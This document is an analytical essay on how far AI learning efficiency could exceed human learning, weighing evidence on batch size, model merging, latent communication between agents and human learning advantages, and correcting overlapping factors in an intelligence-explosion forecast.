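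For the 180 trillion tokens of a 1e28 FLOP run, the formula gives 115 million tokens per batch and 1.6 million steps. To finish in four months, the company would need to complete a step about every six seconds. These figures lie far outside the range of the experiments, but they suggest that a developer can train a model on thousands of years of experience in months without wasting much computation.

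In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the limit changes during training. They took partly trained versions of two language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, and trained each version for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They looked for the largest batch size that didn't noticeably raise the loss. This size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens. A model therefore gains little from parallel experience at first, but can use a great deal once it is partly trained. In the thought experiment, pooling should work better for copies of an eight-year-old than for copies of a newborn.

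Merrill and colleagues used this result to train OLMo 1B with a batch size that grew during training. The model reached a slightly lower loss than in the original run, with 43 per cent fewer sequential steps. But each step processed more text, so the total computation stayed about the same.

Data-parallel training requires fast connections because the copies must share their adjustments at every step. In low-communication training, each copy takes many steps by itself before the program averages the changes, which is closer to the ten children learning separately for an hour. This reduces the traffic between chips, making it easier to train one model in several distant data centres, but each copy does as much arithmetic as before. The copies may learn things that conflict, and the longer they train apart, the more the averaging could lose. Zhang and colleagues tested only copies that synchronised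 at every step, so their estimates of the critical batch size may not apply to low-communication training.

### Merging models after training

Developers can also train the copies separately and merge them afterwards. In the simplest method, weight averaging, they average the value of each parameter across several models that started as the same base model. A related method uses task vectors. A model's task vector lists how much further training changed each of the base model's parameters. Adding scaled versions of several task vectors to the base model produces one model that should have some of the skill of each further-trained model.

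Skills can interfere with each other when developers combine them by averaging models' parameters. If learning algebra raises a parameter by 0.2 and learning chemistry lowers it by 0.2, the average cancels both changes. Averaging also weakens changes that don't conflict. If only one of nine specialists changed a parameter, the merged model keeps a ninth of that change. Two popular methods are meant to limit these losses. TIES removes small changes and settles whether each parameter should rise or fall before combining the rest. DARE removes a random selection of changes and enlarges the others to compensate.

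The largest test so far covers 10,866 merged models. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained specialists in five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming, starting from base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They merged different combinations with four methods and found that the average loss followed a simple curve:

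loss = floor + A/(k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists, b is a small constant, and the floor is the loss that merging would approach with unlimited specialists. If b is zero, merging five specialists achieves 80 per cent of the possible improvement over a single specialist, and merging nine achieves 89 per cent. Larger base models had a lower floor and needed fewer specialists to get close to it. The choice of merging method also mattered less for larger models.

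This doesn't mean that 80 or 89 per cent of the skills survive. The curve starts from the average result of a single specialist, and in the tests across all nine fields, eight are outside its specialty. A merged model can beat this average and still be worse at algebra than the algebra specialist. The average loss across fields can also fall while the model loses one skill entirely.

In the theory that Wang and colleagues use to explain the curve, the merged model approaches the base model plus the average of all the specialists' changes as the number of specialists grows. Merging should therefore keep what the specialists have in common and dilute what only one of them learned. Most of these specialists learned from solutions written by the same AI, DeepSeek-R1, so they may have had a lot in common. Part of what survived merging could be a general way of working through problems. Specialists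 in less closely related jobs might lose more.

Merged models came close to the performance of one model trained on all nine fields together, and the merging itself took negligible computation. But training nine specialists on a ninth of the material each takes about as much computation in total as training one model on all of it. If the merged model is slightly worse, merging gives slightly less learning per operation. Merging saves computation only when the specialists already exist, and then the saving comes from reusing earlier training, as it does with copying.

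### Exchanging internal states

AI systems that work together usually communicate in text, which the sender has to write one token at a time and the receiver has to read. As a transformer reads or writes, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in each of its layers. It keeps them in the KV cache and uses them to process later tokens. If the sender passes on its cache, it doesn't have to write the message, and the receiver gets information that the words might have left out.

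*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one model communicate this way. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. Each of the first three reasons without words by feeding its latest internal state back into itself as the next input, then passes its cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes an answer. The table compares LatentMAS with a team that uses text and with a single model, all based on a model with 8 billion parameters. Each entry gives the score and the running time.

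| Test | Single model | Team using text | Team using internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1%, 449 s | 92.3%, 1,739 s | 93.8%, 543 s |
| Medical exam (MedQA) | 53.0%, 476 s | 75.0%, 1,923 s | 75.3%, 928 s |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 74.4%, 502 s | 80.5%, 1,619 s | 80.5%, 497 s |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 50.0%, 421 s | 53.3%, 2,808 s | 56.7%, 688 s |

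Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from using a team rather than a single agent, and exchanging internal states mainly makes the team faster. Across nine tests, LatentMAS was on average 2.8 per cent more accurate than teams that exchanged text when agents worked in turn, and 4.6 per cent more accurate when several experts reported to a summariser. It was about four times as fast in both cases.

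Models that work together by exchanging text don't always do better than a single model. In the same experiments, a team based on a model with 14 billion parameters scored 63.3 per cent on AIME 2024 when its members worked in turn. The single model got the same score, but the team wrote almost three times as many tokens.

Models with different designs can't use each other's caches directly. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache and combine it with another's. This system, C2C, was about 3 to 5 per cent more accurate than exchanging text and 2.5 times as fast on average. In one pairing of two small models, exchanging text took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the sender to write its message. C2C took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to combine the caches. The receiver answering by itself took 308 milliseconds.

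### Whether the cache carries useful information

A team that does better after exchanging caches may not have exchanged any useful information. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. If the sender's reasoning about the actual question had helped, this should have lowered the score.

For LatentMAS, the result depended on whether the sender knew something that the receiver didn't. In one experiment, the sender saw four invented names, each paired with a code word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, an 8-billion-parameter receiver was correct every time. With a cache containing irrelevant pairs, it was correct 23 to 25 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The receiver also scored 100 per cent when the pairs were in its own prompt,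 so this experiment can't show that internal states work better than words.

On standard tests that the receiver could solve alone, using the wrong cache made almost no difference. On the medical exam, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needed a normal-looking cache more than it needed what the sender had computed about the question. Zou and colleagues had reported a 2.8 per cent advantage over text. For Qwen3 models of three sizes, Cheng and colleagues could rule out a benefit that large from using the right cache.

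Two other systems did worse at passing on private information. C2C's receiver scored about 23 per cent with either the right or the wrong cache. KVComm, which sends the cache from only some of the model's layers, scored 32 per cent with the right cache and 23 per cent with the wrong one.

C2C's design may explain its result. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) points out that C2C converts the cache token by token and requires both models to read the same text. The paper introduces a smaller converter that sends a summary of what the receiver doesn't already know. In early experiments with models that had read different material, this converter improved exact-match accuracy by 23 per cent and was 8.5 times as fast as communicating through text.

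These results limit how much a team can gain from a richer channel. Zou and colleagues calculated that one internal step of the 8-billion-parameter model could in principle carry as much information as 377 tokens of text. The teams became only a few per cent more accurate, so the limited capacity of text was not what held them back on these tests. Later systems send much less and perform nearly as well. *LatCom* (2026) compresses the states from several senders into a fixed number of slots, because much of what they send is redundant. It ran 2.46 times as fast as LatentMAS with similar accuracy. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that sending only selected parts of the cache largely preserved performance, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a system that sends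 the cache from a single layer.

A faster channel also doesn't make agents cooperate well. Cheng and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which agents failed to discover what their teammates could do, or in which their internal states became too similar to add anything. People supervising such a team can't read its messages directly. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, recommends sharing internal states only when agents are closely linked, text is a large part of the cost, and developers can interpret the exchange well enough to find errors.

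### The value of the coordination factor

All the gains in these experiments come from models that have finished training, so an estimate of learning efficiency should set the coordination factor to 1X. Faster exchanges could reduce training computation if AIs practised in teams, but the data quality factor already covers practice that is better and uses less computation. Copying, pooling and merging should also count as 1X. Removing the coordination factor lowers Davidson and Houlden's total by 0.5 to 1 OOM.

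Better coordination could still speed up AI research, but their simulation can represent this more suitably through the returns to adding researchers than through the ceiling on software. They assume that doubling the number of parallel researchers multiplies effective research labour by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. They also assume that progress grows with the square root of this labour, because it also depends on computation for experiments. Thirty times as many researchers would then make progress 30^0.3, or about 2.8, times as fast. If perfect coordination raised the 0.6 to 1, the same researchers would make progress about 5.5 times as fast, which is double the speed-up, and the ceiling on software would stay the same.

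A forecaster who wants a separate multiplier for team output could use 1 to 4X. The high value is the average speed advantage of LatentMAS over text teams, and it applies only where agents spend most of their time communicating. If communication takes a third of a team's computation, eliminating it multiplies output by at most 1.5. A 10X gain would require communication to take 90 per cent of the computation. Better coordination could do more by preventing wasted work. But the experiments used a handful of agents on short questions, so they provide little evidence about thousands of AIs sharing a research project.

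## What human learners have that AI lacks

The factors so far are ways an AI could learn more efficiently than a brain, but people also have advantages over today's AI. They learn from far less data, start life with abilities that evolution shaped, keep learning for decades without losing old skills, decide for themselves what to find out, and have bodies and teachers. Whether an estimator should subtract such an advantage depends on whether software can copy it.

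Suppose ASARA is 4 OOMs less efficient than a person, and other improvements put the effective limits 5 OOMs above human learning, so ASARA has 9 OOMs to go. Suppose also that 1 of the 4 OOMs exists because people remember rare events better. If a developer can write software with an equally good memory, the 4 OOMs already include that gain. Subtracting an OOM from the 9 for human memory would be a mistake, because the best possible software would have that memory too.

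If the advantage instead depends on living tissue and no program on existing chips can reproduce it, imitating people closes only 3 of the 4 OOMs. The other improvements then bring software only 4 OOMs above the human level, and the total falls from 9 to 8. An estimator should therefore deduct only the human advantages that software can't copy.

### Words heard and tokens read

A child hears roughly 100 million words by about age 12. Alibaba's language model Qwen 3, released in 2025, trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words. That is about 270,000 times as many as the child hears. Forethought estimates that today's language models train on 100,000 to 1 million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

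The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn from as much language as a child hears. Researchers compete to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new contest for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. Many of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

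Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, reviewed the leading entries and related experiments and found that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally do worse than people on grammar tests. Even these results overstate what the models can learn from a child's experience. Most of the models went through their text three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. One winning entry took two-thirds of its training text from outside the BabyLM collection, and only about 10 per cent of the total was speech to children.

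Some entries also get indirect help from models trained on far more text. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes an entry that led the multilingual contest when its developers submitted it, 11 points ahead of the organisers' reference model. The entry stayed within the word limit, but its developers had used a large pretrained model to condense and translate the training text.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that BabyLM's organisers limit the number of words and passes but not the number of FLOP. BabyLM therefore measures sample efficiency rather than training efficiency, and the two can differ greatly. One of the organisers' reference models for 2025 had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. By the 6ND rule, that took about 1.2e18 FLOP. A child's brain at 1e15 FLOP per second does 3.8e23 FLOP in 12 years, more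 than 300,000 times as much.

The child also learns to walk, recognise faces and understand other people, so this doesn't show that the model learns more efficiently. But it does show that the estimate can't treat a gap in words as a gap in computation. The 4-OOM gap between ASARA and a person is already measured in total computation, including whatever the AI uses to process extra data.

### Whether the gap in data is real

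Researchers disagree about whether AI needs more data than humans because of a flaw in how it learns, or whether the comparison is unfair because it ignores what humans have already learned. A teenager who has spent 16 years learning how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do may learn to drive in 30 hours, while companies train self-driving systems on billions of miles of data.

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured the value of prior knowledge with a simple platform game. Players normally finished it in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers disguised the objects so that ladders, keys and monsters were no longer recognisable. In a smaller version of the game, removing most of these cues hardly affected an AI that started with no knowledge of them. Comparing an experienced person with an untrained network therefore confuses differences in learning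 speed with differences in prior knowledge.

Counting only words also leaves out most of what a child takes in. Recordings from guinea pigs suggest that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or about 2e15 bits over 12 years of waking life. Qwen 3's training text contains about 1e14 bits, at the 2.8 bits per token implied by Chinchilla's final loss. By this measure, the child receives about 20 times as much data.

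Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, doubts that sensory data explains much of the gap in learning efficiency between humans and AI. Sight provides nearly all of that data, yet people who are blind from birth become just as capable, except at tasks that need sight. Byrnes also argues that the gap remains when AI is given comparable prior experience. No known algorithm, he says, could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks self-driving companies would already use such an algorithm if one existed.

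Others reply that such a model might be too big for a car. One of Tesla's onboard computers has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has roughly 3,000 times as many synapses as that. But by the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would reduce the text needed by only a factor of 4.4 compared with Chinchilla, so size explains very little of a gap of five orders of magnitude.

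This dispute has a limited effect on the estimated ceiling, because under either explanation the gain belongs to the first step of the estimate, where AI catches up with people. If the gap comes mostly from prior knowledge, developers can supply that knowledge. If it comes from a better algorithm, the brain already uses that algorithm, and developers may be able to copy it.

The two sides disagree about how much computation AI would need to catch up. Those who attribute the gap to how the comparison is made expect most ways of closing it to use more computation per example. Byrnes has guessed that one consumer graphics card could train human-level AI from scratch. A card that does 8e13 FLOP per second would need about 400 years to perform 1e24 FLOP, so he must expect a brain-like algorithm to need far less computation than the baseline.

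### What evolution built in

Babies are born with circuits suited to seeing and moving, along with drives such as hunger and curiosity that direct what they learn. The baseline of 1e24 FLOP leaves out the evolutionary computation that produced these circuits and drives.

Including even a small part of evolution's computation would reverse the result of the first step. If we follow one line of human ancestors over the past million years, counting one brain at a time and giving each the computing rate of a modern brain, the total is about 3e28 FLOP. That is three times what Davidson and Houlden assume for training ASARA, so by this count ASARA would learn more efficiently than people. But evolution selected genomes and did not pass on what each brain had learned, so most of those operations contributed nothing to the abilities a baby inherits.

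An AI might be able to inherit the advantages that evolution gave human learners. The genome is small enough to fit on a memory stick, so storing an equivalent starting point would be easy. A developer who found one could build it into every later model, just as every baby inherits a genome without repeating evolution. AI also picks up some inherited knowledge indirectly, because people with evolved minds wrote the text it learns from.

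Lee and colleagues showed in 2026 that developers can create some useful starting points without evolution. The researchers trained a model to predict grids of cells that change according to hidden rules, then trained it on language. Starting with about 160 million tokens of these grids made the later training 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and helped more than starting with ten times as much ordinary web text. The model seemed to have learned to work out a rule from examples, which is also useful for language.

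The effective limits describe the best possible software, so they already assume that someone has found the best starting point. The deduction for evolved abilities should therefore be 1X, which is no deduction. But finding that starting point could take so much computation that an explosion stops well below the limits. A forecaster can represent this with a lower value of r, the return on research effort.

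### The part of childhood that software may not shorten

A commenter on a paper about three types of intelligence explosion called it implausible that software could improve by the 13 orders of magnitude estimated in the February 2025 note by Davidson and colleagues, 8 of them beyond human learning. The commenter argued that people spend at least 10 per cent of their first decade building a model of the world, and that evolution has heavily optimised at least the first two years of this, so better schooling could do little to reduce the total learning a person needs.

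Davidson agreed that 13 OOMs sounded like a lot, but said the possible improvements on the brain had easily added up to more than 8. He asked whether the commenter accepted that learning after age five or six could become several OOMs more efficient. He also pointed out that the objection didn't address undertraining. The commenter answered that learning in the first year or two seems close to the best evolution can do, while learning around age ten is probably far from it.

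The commenter's argument has a simple mathematical form. If software can't reduce a share s of the computation, and it makes the rest g times as efficient, then:

total gain = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/g)

If s is 10 per cent, making everything else 10 times as efficient gives a total gain of 5.3X. Making it 1,000 times as efficient gives 9.9X, and no value of g can raise the total above 10X. The table shows the limit for different parts of a 30-year lifetime, assuming the brain does the same amount of computation every year.

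| Part that software can't reduce | Share of 30 years | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | 17% | 6X |
| Three years | 10% | 10X |
| First two years | 6.7% | 15X |
| One year (a tenth of the first decade) | 3.3% | 30X |
| 110 days | 1% | 100X |
| One day | 0.009% | 11,000X |

A gain of 4 OOMs, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, would allow only about a day of irreducible learning. The smallest amount the commenter proposed, one year, would limit the gain to 1.5 OOMs.

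However, these limits apply to downward gains, not the upward gains that Davidson and Houlden's range covers. Suppose a developer has 1e24 FLOP and must use 1e23 of it for an irreducible childhood. If the remaining 9e23 FLOP are 10,000 times as productive, they are equivalent to 9e27 FLOP of human-style learning. The upward gain is then about 9,000X instead of 10,000X, so the childhood reduces it by less than 0.05 OOMs. The 10X limit would apply to upward gains only if a more capable learner needed a proportionally longer childhood.

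Even for downward gains, an experience that can't be shortened may still take less computation. Evolution tuned infancy for a brain with about 1e14 synapses, but a smaller network might go through the same two years of experience with far fewer operations per second. This is why Davidson's point about undertraining matters. The objection is strong against the claim that an AI could become an expert with a tiny fraction of a lifetime's computation, but much weaker against claims about what an AI could learn with a full lifetime's computation.

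### Learning without forgetting

People add new skills throughout their lives and keep most of the old ones. A neural network that trains only on new material tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples with new ones, but if half the examples are old, learning the new material takes twice as much computation.

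Most deployed language models avoid the problem by not changing their parameters. They adapt only through in-context learning, which uses information in the text they are processing. Forethought considers this much more sample-efficient than training from scratch, but less flexible than human learning and unable to work over such long periods.

In-context learning takes a lot of data to develop. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) wanted to test models by putting instructions in a prompt instead of training them further, but found that 100 million words were too few for in-context learning to develop reliably. They cite earlier work in which the mechanism behind in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child picks up new words from a few examples long before hearing that much language.

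Forethought expects that when a company's AI systems first make as much research progress as its human staff, they will still be weaker than people in these respects but will compensate with greater numbers, speed and knowledge. A reader of the article questioned whether an explosion could begin that way, because researchers need to develop good judgement about new ideas from only a few results. If the reader is right, poor sample efficiency would delay the explosion but not lower the ceiling.

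Forgetting can also make the first gap larger than it looks. A person's 1e24 FLOP covers 30 years of continuous updating, while ASARA's 1e28 covers one training run. If the company had to repeat a tenth of that run whenever its AI learned a new field, ten fields would double the total and widen the gap by 0.3 OOMs. The brain learns new fields without such repetition, so there is no reason to think that software never could. The deduction from the ceiling should therefore be 1X, which leaves the ceiling unchanged.

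### Choosing what to learn

A person who is confused can ask a question or run a test, but a language model learning to predict text has to take whatever text comes next. This can make a large difference to how many examples a learner needs. Suppose a machine has 1,000 settings and sounds an alarm above one unknown setting. Someone who chooses the tests can find the threshold in ten by halving the range each time. Someone who is shown the results of random settings would need about 1,500 on average to see the two settings on either side of the threshold.

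Real subjects rarely allow such an efficient search, and AI has so far gained much less from adapting its own training. The winning entry in the 10-million-word section of the 2025 BabyLM contest hid easily predicted words less often than hard ones during training. But Bazin and colleagues report that ordering the text in a way people had judged suitable for a learner did not consistently help.

Reinforcement learning offers a closer equivalent to curiosity. Developers can reward a program for reaching situations it hasn't seen before, so it keeps exploring even when it earns no points. DeepMind's Agent57 used such rewards to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari test, including games where random play almost never succeeds. It needed far more play than a person does, but it shows that developers can copy at least some of this human advantage.

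### Bodies and teachers

Children handle objects while adults name them, point at them and correct mistakes. Attempts to give small language models similar experience have not yet produced a clear advantage. No entry in the 2024 BabyLM contest for learning from text and images beat the organisers' reference models, and Charpentier and colleagues still found such models difficult to train in 2025. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently help models learn grammar.

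The 2025 contest also let models learn from a teacher. In the organisers' example, a small model continued a piece of text, and a larger one corrected the grammar and sense of what it wrote. The small model then trained on the correction and learned to prefer it to its own version. Models with a teacher generally scored lower than those that simply read text. This is weak evidence against the value of human teaching, because a parent can respond to what a child is looking at or trying to do, and these teachers could not.

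In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes argues that an AI could learn mostly from videos, books and virtual worlds, then practise briefly in the real world. People adapt quickly to virtual reality after a lifetime in the real world, so he expects an AI trained in virtual worlds to adapt quickly to the real one. If he is wrong and an AI needs years with a robot body, training would take longer because the robot would have to wait for things like a kettle boiling. It would not necessarily need more FLOP, and the estimate doesn't measure time.

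### Fitting the software to existing chips

Davidson and Houlden concede that evolution fitted the brain's learning methods to its hardware, while an AI in a software explosion has to use existing chips. Software may be unable to copy this advantage. A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, whereas a chip has to move each parameter from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 1e15 operations a second, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, but it holds only 80 gigabytes. Matching the brain's number of connections with 1e14 parameters at 2 bytes each would take 200,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 2,500 H100s.

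Moving the parameters also takes time. The H100 can read or write about 3.3e12 bytes a second, so it has to do about 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A network that learned from one example at a time would do about 6 operations per parameter while reading and writing a total of 4 bytes, or 1.5 operations per byte, so the chip would use only about 0.5% of its capacity. Large batches avoid this problem and waste little computation in ordinary training, but they might not suit a brain-like method that has to update after every experience.

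Estimates should not include a general penalty for human engineering being worse than nature. Ajeya Cotra applied a similar penalty in a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She multiplied the same 1e24 FLOP by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because artificial devices often use more energy than their natural counterparts. Byrnes objects that this counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into the operations a computer would need. He thinks the true factor is below 1, since a computer could run the brain's algorithm directly without simulating neurons. For example, 30 neurons might produce a rhythm that a program could calculate with a single sine function.

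A deduction of 1 to 10X, or 0 to 1 OOM, is reasonable for existing hardware. The low value applies if the best learning methods work well in large batches, as today's do. The high value applies if the best methods would leave chips idle 90 per cent of the time and nobody can find an equally good method that fits the chips better. Idle time doesn't reduce what an AI learns from each operation, so a comparison of learning per FLOP alone should leave this deduction out. A forecast of a software explosion should include it because the company can't replace its chips with ones that suit the new software.

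## Combining the factors without counting a gain twice

Davidson and Houlden multiply their seven factors to estimate how far human learning is below the effective limits. Multiplication gives the right total only if every factor is a separate gain and no factor changes the size of another. The total is also easy to misread, because seven high values are much less likely to occur together than any one alone. Unless a source is named, the combined figures below are new calculations from the published ranges and formulas.

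### From 14 orders of magnitude to 10

The seven low values multiply to 3.9 OOMs and the high values to 14, but the first published version of the paper gave the upper total as 12. After a reader pointed out the error in a comment, Davidson corrected the total but left the final upper value at 10, so the simulation results stayed the same. The paper reduces the total to 10 because it seemed extremely high and because some gains might appear in more than one row. These reasons originally had to justify removing 2 OOMs, but after the correction they had to justify removing 4. The figure of 10 is therefore a judgement about what seems believable, not a calculation based on how much the rows overlap.

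Davidson reran the simulation with an upper value of 16 to see how much the cut mattered. This restored the full 14 OOMs and added 2 in case some of the ranges were too low, such as the gain from relevance, which the paper describes as "at least" 3 to 10X. The chance of compressing three years of progress into one hardly changed, but the chance of compressing ten years into one rose from roughly 15 to 25 per cent. The chance of compressing more than 15 years into four months rose from almost zero to about 10 per cent. An upper value of 16 seemed too high to Davidson, but he thought it was reasonable for someone else to use.

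The paper made no such adjustment at the bottom of the range, which stayed at 4 OOMs. A suspiciously high total is a reason to doubt only the top of the range, but double counting inflates both ends. If two rows describe the same 3X gain, the low total includes 9X instead of 3X.

### One gain under two names

Relevance and data quality are the easiest factors to confuse. Suppose a student spends 100 hours reading, and 10 of those hours teach everything the student learns. One estimator could call the other 90 hours irrelevant and credit AI with a 10X gain from relevance. Another could say the average hour was only a tenth as good as it could have been, and credit AI with a 10X gain from quality. Multiplying the two gains gives 100X, but both come from skipping the same 90 hours, which makes learning only 10X more efficient. The two factors are separate only if the estimator judges quality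 on the relevant hours alone.

The same improvement in learning could be counted under physical constraints, variation between humans or fundamental algorithm improvements. Backpropagation, for instance, could appear under physical constraints because living tissue probably can't carry it out, or under fundamental improvements because it didn't evolve. Similarly, if the most able people learn three times as efficiently because their brains adjust connections in a slightly better way, and the best possible version of that adjustment is worth 10X, then the 10X already includes the 3X.

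The gains from long training and from learning in parallel overlap. One learner could study for 1,000 lifetimes, or 1,000 copies could study for one lifetime each and pool the results. Either way, the model learns from 1,000 lifetimes of experience, and the undertraining factor already includes the benefit. Davidson and Houlden's table doesn't count this gain twice, because its coordination factor covers copies that exchange internal states. An estimator who took that factor to include pooled experience would count the gain twice.

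The name of an improvement doesn't always show where its benefit comes from. Hoffmann and colleagues mention language models that can look up passages in a large collection of text while they work. This changes the model's design, but it effectively multiplies the number of tokens the model sees by about ten. An estimator could easily count the gain twice, once as a better algorithm and once as better data.

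The correction for overlap is largest if all the factors in a family describe the same gain, because then only the largest factor in each family counts.

| Family | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | 10X | 100,000X |
| Relevance and data quality | 3X | 300X |
| Physical constraints, human variation and fundamental improvements | 3X | 100X |
| Coordination | 3X | 10X |
| Product | 270X (2.4 OOMs) | 3e10X (10.5 OOMs) |

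If coordination also meant pooled experience, it would join the first family, and the range would fall to between 2.0 and 9.5 OOMs.

Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, since sharing weights across a network, for example, is different from inheriting a slightly better brain. At the upper end, though, it gives almost the same result as Davidson and Houlden's cut to 10. In effect, they assumed roughly complete overlap at the upper end and none at the lower end. Assuming complete overlap at both ends would lower the bottom of the range from about 4 to 2.4 OOMs.

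With the 2 OOMs that Davidson and Houlden allow at the low end of the first step, this would put ASARA's starting point 4.4 OOMs below the limits instead of 6. At their rate of one year of progress per OOM, software could then deliver only 4.4 years of progress before reaching those limits, and progress would slow well before that. Lowering the bottom end of the range would therefore reduce the 60 per cent chance of compressing three years of progress into one, which hardly changed when Davidson raised the top end.

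### Gains that change one another

Two gains can be completely different and still not multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared transformers with the older LSTM, also tested directly whether gains multiply. The researchers took a small modern transformer, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. With an older way of encoding word order, for example, it needed 1.44 times as much computation.

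| Comparison | Gain predicted by multiplying | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer and one with four older components | 3.55X | 1.33X |
| Modern transformer and LSTM | 21.7X | 7.9X |

The size of the shortfall depends on the method. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, they measured gains of 2.7X and 5.9X, both still below the predictions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so putting in one old part does more harm than that part did in its original setting, just as a 1908 engine might run worse in a modern car than in its original car.

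Davidson and Houlden's total may still not be too high. The experiment removed improvements one at a time from the finished design, while Davidson and Houlden start from the brain and add them one at a time. Testing a new part in an old design could understate its benefit. For example, Adam, a popular method for deciding how far to adjust each parameter, saves computation when developers train transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other methods. Researchers who judged Adam only by its effect on LSTMs might have underestimated it.

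The gains from correcting undertraining and from relevance interact, so multiplying them together underestimates the joint gain. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, correcting the brain's shortage of data saves 4.7 OOMs if the brain takes in 1e9 data points in a lifetime and learns from all of them. If only a tenth of those data points are relevant, adding 1 OOM for relevance gives 5.7 OOMs, but the formula gives a joint saving of 6.5.

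| | All experience is relevant | A tenth is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant data points | 1e9 | 1e8 |
| Brain's reducible loss | 1.25 | 2.37 |
| Brain's computation | 6e23 FLOP | 6e23 FLOP |
| Least computation that reaches the same loss | 1.3e19 FLOP | 2.0e17 FLOP |
| Saving | 4.7 OOMs | 6.5 OOMs |

The original estimate of 4.7 OOMs was based on the assumption that the brain learned from everything it experienced. If nine-tenths of that experience taught it nothing relevant, the brain learned less, and the AI has an easier target. A well-proportioned model can reach it with less data and fewer parameters. Because both shrink, the computation the model needs falls by a factor of about 65 instead of 10.

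The gap remains with other estimates of the constants. With the unrounded constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the source files of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, the joint saving is 6.4 OOMs, compared with 5.5 from simple addition. With Besiroglu and colleagues' own refitted constants, the figures are 6.7 and 5.7.

An estimator therefore has to discount irrelevant experience before calculating the gain from correcting undertraining. In that order, skipping the irrelevant material saves 1 OOM and correcting the proportions saves 5.5. Simple addition would be right if all 1e9 data points were useful to the human and the AI then got material ten times better. In that case, the brain would perform as well as the original calculation assumed, and the total saving would be 5.7 OOMs.

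These are all downward gains, and upward gains combine differently. With 1e24 FLOP and fully relevant experience, the upward gain from correcting undertraining is 2.7 OOMs. If only a tenth of the human's experience is relevant, the total is 3.7 OOMs, so the gains simply add. But if all the human's experience is relevant and the AI's material is ten times better, the total is only 3.3 OOMs. This is because a brain that is short of data improves quickly with extra experience, so it needs less than four times as much to match what a well-proportioned learner gains from tenfold better material.

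So the product of a 10X gain in data and the gain from longer training can be too low, correct or too high. Which of these happens depends on whether the estimator measures upward or downward, and on whether the 10X repairs a flaw in human experience or goes beyond it. The same problem would arise with any formula in which one shortage can hide another.

### Why the high ends don't add up to a likely high total

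Even if the factors neither overlap nor interact, 14 OOMs is a poor estimate of a high but plausible total, because it requires all seven factors to be at the top of their ranges together. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, some will usually be high and others low, and the chance that all seven land in the top tenth is one in ten million.

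Under the same assumptions, the middle 90 per cent of totals runs from about 6.6 to 11.2 OOMs, centred on 8.9. About two-thirds of the variance comes from undertraining, because its range is twice as wide as the next widest. Narrowing that range would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the total more than narrowing all the others.

The factors probably aren't independent, though. Davidson collected the ideas and the guesses by interviewing people, so shared optimism would raise every estimate. The true values could also be linked. The gains from removing physical constraints, extending human variation and finding better algorithms would all be small if evolution came close to the best possible way of learning, and could all be large if it did badly.

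| Assumption about the seven factors | Middle 90 per cent of totals |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 6.6 to 11.2 OOMs |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.5 | Roughly 5.2 to 12.6 OOMs |
| They all rise and fall together | 4.4 to 13.4 OOMs |

Some links would narrow the range instead. Human variation and undertraining, for example, are unlikely to reach their highest values together, because those values rest on conflicting assumptions about brain size.

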